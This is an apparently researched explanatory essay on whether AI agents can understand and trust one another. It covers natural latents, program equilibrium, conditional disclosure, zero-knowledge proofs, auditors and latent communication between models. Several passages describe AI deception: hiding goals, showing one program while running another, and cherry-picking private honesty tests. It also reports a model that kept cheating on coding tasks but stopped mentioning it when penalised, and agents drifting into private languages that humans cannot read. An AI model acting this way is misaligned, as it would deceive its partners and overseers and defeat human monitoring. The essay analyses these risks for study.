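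Agents may be able to work together without matching representations. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, in which models behaved alike although their internal representations did not align. Simple translations between representations can also be effective. Huh and colleagues describe earlier work that connected a vision model to a language model with just a single linear map, and the combined system could answer questions about pictures.

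The tests give fairly good evidence that present models share broad categories such as cars and dogs, but little evidence that they share finer distinctions. The tests are less informative about agents with no common background, because all these models learned from photographs people chose to take and sentences they chose to write.

### When translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what properties a concept must have for a mind that uses it to be certain that another mind can express it. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin.

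Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each observe two distant parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. The theorem holds under three conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | In the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on observables | Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both parts | They expect the same thermometer readings |
| Mediation | Each agent's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common | Once Alice knows the temperature, one part's molecules tell her nothing more about the other's |
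| Redundancy | Either part alone is enough to work out Alice's latent | She can measure the temperature in either place |

A latent that meets the last two conditions is a natural latent. If Alice has one, Bob's latent must contain all the information in it, whatever concepts he uses. Each part of the gas reveals the temperature, so the temperature is something the parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine the temperature too.

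Translation is guaranteed in only one direction. Bob might keep track of every molecule in one part of the gas. He could then calculate the temperature Alice uses to describe the gas, but she could not recover his description of the molecules from the temperature. Translation works in both directions only if both agents use natural latents. A stronger mind may therefore be able to express a weaker mind's concepts in its own terms without the weaker mind being able to follow the stronger one's.

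Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of concept offers this guarantee. Bob can use the exact state of either part as his latent. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each part alone determines her concept, which is the redundancy condition.

The mediation and redundancy conditions can hold approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers nearly always match, but they can differ if the coin is almost fair. This leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict Carol's answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

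The agreement condition is stricter. One reply in an online discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theorem does not allow for small errors in this condition, though there are partial workarounds. Two minds of very different ability will often make different predictions, because the stronger one notices patterns that the other misses. They would have to find some part of the world that both predict equally well and agree on how to divide it into pieces. Many parts of the world also have no natural latent.

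Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. Alice and Bob still have to find it, and that could take more time or memory than either of them has.

### Shared concepts and hidden goals

Two AIs can have the same concept of a forest and disagree about whether to plant one or clear it. A chess program designed to lose as quickly as possible needs much the same knowledge of the board as one designed to win. The tests of AI models compare how networks arrange pictures and sentences, so they don't measure what an agent would do with those concepts.

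There is good reason to expect minds to converge more in their beliefs than in their goals. A mind with a mistaken idea of temperature makes predictions that fail, which gives it a reason to change the idea. Wanting to fill the universe with staples doesn't cause false predictions, so a mind with that goal has no similar reason to change it. Competition might favour some goals over others, but agents that wait before using resources to pursue their values could weaken that pressure. Minds could therefore have similar concepts without developing the common values that Bostrom lists as one route to a singleton.

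Goals can also fail to meet the conditions that guarantee translation. Suppose an AI keeps its word in 1,000 small trades. Both an honest AI and one that plans to cheat once a deal is worth more than a million would do this. Either half of the record is enough to show that the AI honours small deals, so that fact is easy to share. But even the full record doesn't show what the AI will do in a large deal, so an observer who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still think so after all 1,000 trades.

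The discussion of *Natural Latents* also raises the difficulty that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not determine. Two agents might agree on every reading from a computer that runs a simulated person and still be unable to agree on whether that person is happy. If one agent's goal is to make such people happy, the other may not know what would count as success.

Reading an agent's mind directly would help, but it might not identify the goal either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity between networks cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, a frog snaps at both flies and small dark pellets. Its brain state could represent flies, in which case it mistakes the pellets for flies, or it could represent anything small and dark. Similarly, an AI that has always collected diamonds might want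 diamonds or anything its instruments classify as a diamond. The difference would appear only if someone offered it a fake that its instruments could not detect.

An agent may also have reasons to hide what it wants, which makes all of these problems worse.

Some of what an agent wants is easy to guess. Energy is useful for nearly any goal, so a staple-maker and a music lover should both accept it as payment, much as Minsky hoped space and time could serve as a common currency. But because nearly every agent wants energy, an observer who sees one collecting it learns very little about what the agent will use it for.

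## Would it pay agents to stay understandable to one another?

Agents that can understand each other may still prefer to hide their workings. If others can read an AI, they have more reason to trust it, trade with it and sign treaties with it. They can also merge with it more safely, because a partner that understands the designs behind a joint successor can check that successor more easily. But a readable AI reveals its weaknesses and plans, and may have to think more slowly.

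### Programs that read each other

Suppose again that two AIs score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If they meet only once, each does best by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players can cooperate in the dilemma if their programs can read each other's code. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can inspect the other before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise cheats. Both then cooperate and score 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats, so the player who switched scores at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so Tennenholtz called the pair a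 program equilibrium. The players don't need a court to enforce cooperation or a second meeting to reward it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium. The result can also be very unequal. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to punish it, which here is 1. For example, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 40 percent of the time, as long as each program's code exactly matches what the other checks for. The first player then averages 1.2 and the second 4.2, but the first would get at most 1 by switching programs. Agents would therefore still have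 to bargain over which programs to submit.

### From copies to proofs

The copy-only program is fragile. Programmers often add comments, notes that have no effect on what a program does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will cheat each other if they differ by a single comment. If a population contained ten equally common versions, each would meet its own version a tenth of the time and average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, barely more than the 1 it would get if everyone always cheated.

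In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proof instead of comparing texts. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise cheats. If its rules of proof never prove anything false, no other program can exploit it.

When two FairBots meet, the outcome is less obvious, because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. If a system of logic can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the FairBots' code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate,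 so each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely cheat that program. Another program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring proof that its partner would cheat a program that always cheats.

| Program | Meets the same design in different code | Meets one that always cooperates | Meets one that always cheats |
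|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cheats |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cheats | Cheats |

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that two programs like FairBot still cooperate even if each gives up after trying every proof up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. They asked about 100 computer science students and faculty to predict the result, and around 95 percent guessed that the search would fail.

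A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will cheat looks more generous but does worse. When two of these programs meet, a proof that both will cheat would make both cheat, so Löb's theorem guarantees that they find such a proof and cheat. Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could fail in the same way. Two organisations that cooperate only because neither knows enough to expect betrayal might stop once they can inspect each other's records.

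Searching for proofs can also take impossibly long. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of 20 symbols, and most useful proofs are much longer. Programs could avoid the search by trying a known proof first, but that works only if their designs are similar enough for the proof to apply.

A program can also simulate the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program occasionally cooperate without simulating its partner and otherwise copy what its partner would do against it. If it skips the simulation 5 percent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also favour simulation because it treats programs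 the same if they behave the same, even when their code differs.

### When others reward being readable

A program that requires proof that its partner will cooperate rewards partners for being easy to analyse. It cheats a partner whose code is too tangled to check, even if that partner would have cooperated.

Suppose an AI has to give up half a point per meeting to keep its code readable. With a partner that demands proof, it gets at most 1 point if it is unreadable, and 3 points, before subtracting that half point, if it is readable and cooperates. If all other partners treat it the same either way, readable agents do better when more than a quarter of partners demand proof, and unreadable agents do better when fewer do. It might therefore be stable for all agents to be readable, and also for none to be.

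Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which higher-scoring programs became more common. When programs could read each other completely, every population ended up cooperating fully. With a set of ten programs, 97.5 percent did. In the eight-program game, every fully cooperative equilibrium included a program like FairBot. But the programs could read each other without using any resources, so the simulations leave out what agents might have to give up to stay readable.

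### Language models that write open programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can play games of this kind. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. Models made more mistakes about programs that acted partly at random. Current models are far more capable than the ones tested.

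In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 played against each other by writing programs. Each wrote ten versions and could see the opponent's previous code before every revision. Some were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where useful. The deceivers tried more tricks but did not score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which of the three types would spread if higher scores led to more copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceivers was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the type told only to maximise its score took over.

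The results are weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation. Each match lasted ten rounds, so programs could also cooperate by returning favours, and their direct use of each other's code fell sharply after the first version. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study by Hutter in which learning agents that could see each other's workings failed to settle on cooperation. Most importantly, the players could read only the submitted programs, not the model that wrote them, and a model that writes an honest program could later write a treacherous one.

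### Showing one mind and running another

Tennenholtz's shared computer guarantees that the program a player reads is the one that runs. Without it, an AI could publish a cooperative program and use a different one to control its factories. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, readable code makes no difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players then cheat in the only equilibrium where each settles on one program.

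The researchers also studied programs that see each other only partly. Each program estimates which opponent it faces and cooperates if it is sure enough that the opponent is one it would cooperate with. When programs had to be 80 percent sure, they all cheated if their view removed 47 percent of their uncertainty about the opponent, and all cooperated if it removed 48 percent. When they had to be only 50 percent sure, removing 14 percent was enough for cooperation. When they had to be certain, they needed a full view of the opponent to cooperate. This jump depends partly on how the researchers treated a few pairings whose outcome rests on an unsolved problem in logic, but the results suggest that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation suddenly.

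Watching an agent's behaviour is not a reliable way to tell which program it runs. In the game Bulls and Cows, a host chooses a secret number and tells a guesser how many digits of each guess are right. A dishonest host can avoid choosing a number, as long as its answers all fit at least one possible number. In simulations, *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) found that such a host made games 41 percent longer without contradicting itself. The guesser can prevent this only by making the host commit to a number before the first guess.

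Cryptography offers a way to make such commitments. The host can publish a short fingerprint computed from the number and some random padding. The fingerprint does not reveal the number, but the host can't later find a different number that matches it. An AI could publish a fingerprint of its program in the same way.

A fingerprint still doesn't show which machine controls the factories. Inspectors could check the hardware, or the parties could build a computer together and watch each other do it. It is probably safest if the program the partner reads also holds the assets, as a jointly built successor would.

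### What openness exposes

A partner that can read an AI's code may also be able to copy the AI and practise against the copy in private. Suppose one message in 100,000 would trick the AI into handing over its savings. A rival that had to try messages on the real AI would soon arouse suspicion, but a rival with a copy could try 300,000 messages overnight and have a 95 percent chance of finding one that works.

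A program can be open about its strategy and still surprise an enemy. It can say that it will choose between two attacks at random, as long as nobody can predict the random number it will use. But randomizing can't protect a plan that works only if the enemy has never thought of it, or a weakness that can't be moved.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that is stronger than its rival believes. In a dispute over territory, the rival offers too small a share, so the country rejects the offer and they go to war. The country could let inspectors measure its army, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the rival would gain 4 from a surprise attack on the weak point and lose 6 from an attack on the other place. If it has to guess, it would lose 1 on average, so it doesn't attack. It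 would attack if it knew the weak point, so the country refuses the inspection that could have prevented the war.

Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's program will do the same and then carry out the agreed deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that in their model this can support any efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure without a deal. But the solution again relies on each side running the program it shows.

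Even a peaceful partner can use what it learns to demand better terms. In *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), one party sets the terms of a deal. If it knew exactly what the other would accept, it would leave the other with no gain. The weaker party can sometimes end up worse off just because it has evidence it could show, since the other side may draw conclusions if it doesn't show it.

### Revealing only what a deal needs

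Agents could avoid many of these drawbacks by revealing a few facts and hiding the rest. One true fact can be enough to change a partner's behaviour. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player avoids one path because the other player might choose a bad outcome there. When the other player truthfully commits to choosing the better outcome, the cautious player takes that path, and the other player gets 3 instead of 2.

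In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an AI wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that two balls have different colours. The inspector hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks the AI whether they were swapped. An AI that saw no difference would guess right half the time, so it would have about a one in a million chance of getting 20 answers right in a row. The inspector learns that the balls differ, but not what colour either one is.

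An AI could use more complicated proofs to show that a secret program obeys a treaty. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how someone could commit to hidden rules, such as a secret minimum price in an auction, and then apply them in a way that exposes any violation. Such proofs can take far more computation than running the program itself. They also need a precise claim, such as "this program never opens the vault without two keys" rather than "this program will never betray you."

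An agent that chooses what to reveal can also choose misleading evidence. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of passing an honesty test. If it takes the test ten times in private, it has a 99.9 percent chance of passing at least once, and it can show only that result. The economists Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) found in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that the ability to run extra tests in secret can make an agent less persuasive if others are unsure enough how many it could run.

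### Auditors and common standards

A trusted auditor could look at everything and report only what a deal requires. Bostrom suggests that audits could also replace showy displays of wealth, since lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches. Suppose an AI can prove it is rich either by destroying 100 units of wealth or by paying an auditor 2 units to confirm its balance. Both signals may be equally hard to fake, but the audit costs an honest AI much less.

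The auditor then becomes a target for bribes and theft. Two AIs could reduce this risk by building the auditor together, running it in a sealed room and erasing it after it answers one agreed yes-or-no question. They would also have to limit the number of questions, because 20 yes-or-no answers can identify a secret among a million possibilities.

Once auditing is cheap, agents that value their privacy may have to give it up. Suppose four AIs are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a partner that can't tell them apart and offers each the average, 70. The best two get themselves audited and earn more. The partner now knows that the other two are worth 50 on average, so the third, worth 60, also asks for an audit. Only the worst stays silent, so the partner can infer what it is worth. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that economists have found this kind of unravelling under a range of conditions. The unravelling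 can fail if an audit is expensive or reveals something else, such as a weak point, or if partners think that a silent agent may have no way to prove its worth.

Agents could make both auditing and trade easier by using common standards. In his outsourcing scenario, Bostrom expects modules that follow a common standard to work better with others and so earn more, which pushes the rest to adopt it. Twenty designs would need 190 translators to connect every pair directly, but only 20 if each translated to and from one shared format. Bostrom also allows for several rival standards, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

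Agents can share a standard for messages without revealing what they want, just as two banks can exchange payments without knowing each other's plans. A standard that covered goals and reasoning would reveal more, but it would also restrict how agents could redesign themselves. An AI that discovered a much better way to think might have to choose between using it and remaining understandable to others. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

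### Private languages and shared thoughts

Agents that work closely together have a reason to stop using language that outsiders understand. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues trained pairs of AI negotiators and found that their messages drifted away from normal English when both kept learning from each other. The researchers prevented this by letting only one of the two learn.

Language models can also communicate without words. Normally, one model turns its internal numbers into text and the next turns that text back into numbers, which loses much of the detail. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Ramesh and Li paused one model partway through its calculation and mixed in another model's internal numbers. This improved results by up to 27 percent compared with exchanging text and used less than a quarter of the computation.

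Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to translate one model's working memory into a form another model could use. Pairs of models linked this way were about 3 to 5 percent more accurate than when they exchanged text, and at least twice as fast. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, had teams of agents pass on their internal states without extra training. These teams worked about four times as fast as teams whose agents communicated in text, and produced over 70 percent fewer tokens.

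These experiments suggest that close partners could gain a lot from direct exchange, but strangers might gain much less. Zou's agents were copies of one model, and Fu's needed a translator trained for each pair. All the agents were also cooperating. An AI that lets a stranger write directly into its working memory gives the stranger more influence than a message would, and the stranger can deceive it this way as easily as with words.

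Conflict gives agents another reason to use private languages. Allies might share a code that nobody else can read, so that they can communicate without their enemies listening. Competition could produce groups whose members understand each other very well but barely understand outsiders. These groups could still publish their treaties in a common language, much as armies use codes for orders and ordinary language for peace talks.

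### Readable to machines, unreadable to humans

Agents could stay understandable to each other even if humans can no longer understand them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced all the names in their programs with meaningless strings, which would make the code very hard for most people to follow, but o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 87.6 to 84.2 percent.

Keeping humans informed can reduce performance. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. When they also rewarded it for convincing a much smaller model, its solutions became easier for people to check, but it gained less accuracy. This is hopeful for humans, because AIs that stay understandable to weaker AIs might also remain readable to people.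 However, the problems were simple, and the result might not hold for work that no human could do.

An agent penalised for what it reveals may learn to seem readable while hiding what it does. Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported in 2025 that a model which cheated on programming tasks often said so in its written reasoning. When they penalised it for such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

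AIs have a reason to stay understandable to each other as long as they need each other's trust. They have the same reason to stay understandable to humans only while humans own something the AIs want or can enforce rules against them. If humans lost that power, they might have to rely on AI auditors to explain what the other AIs were doing, and would need some way to check that the auditors were honest.
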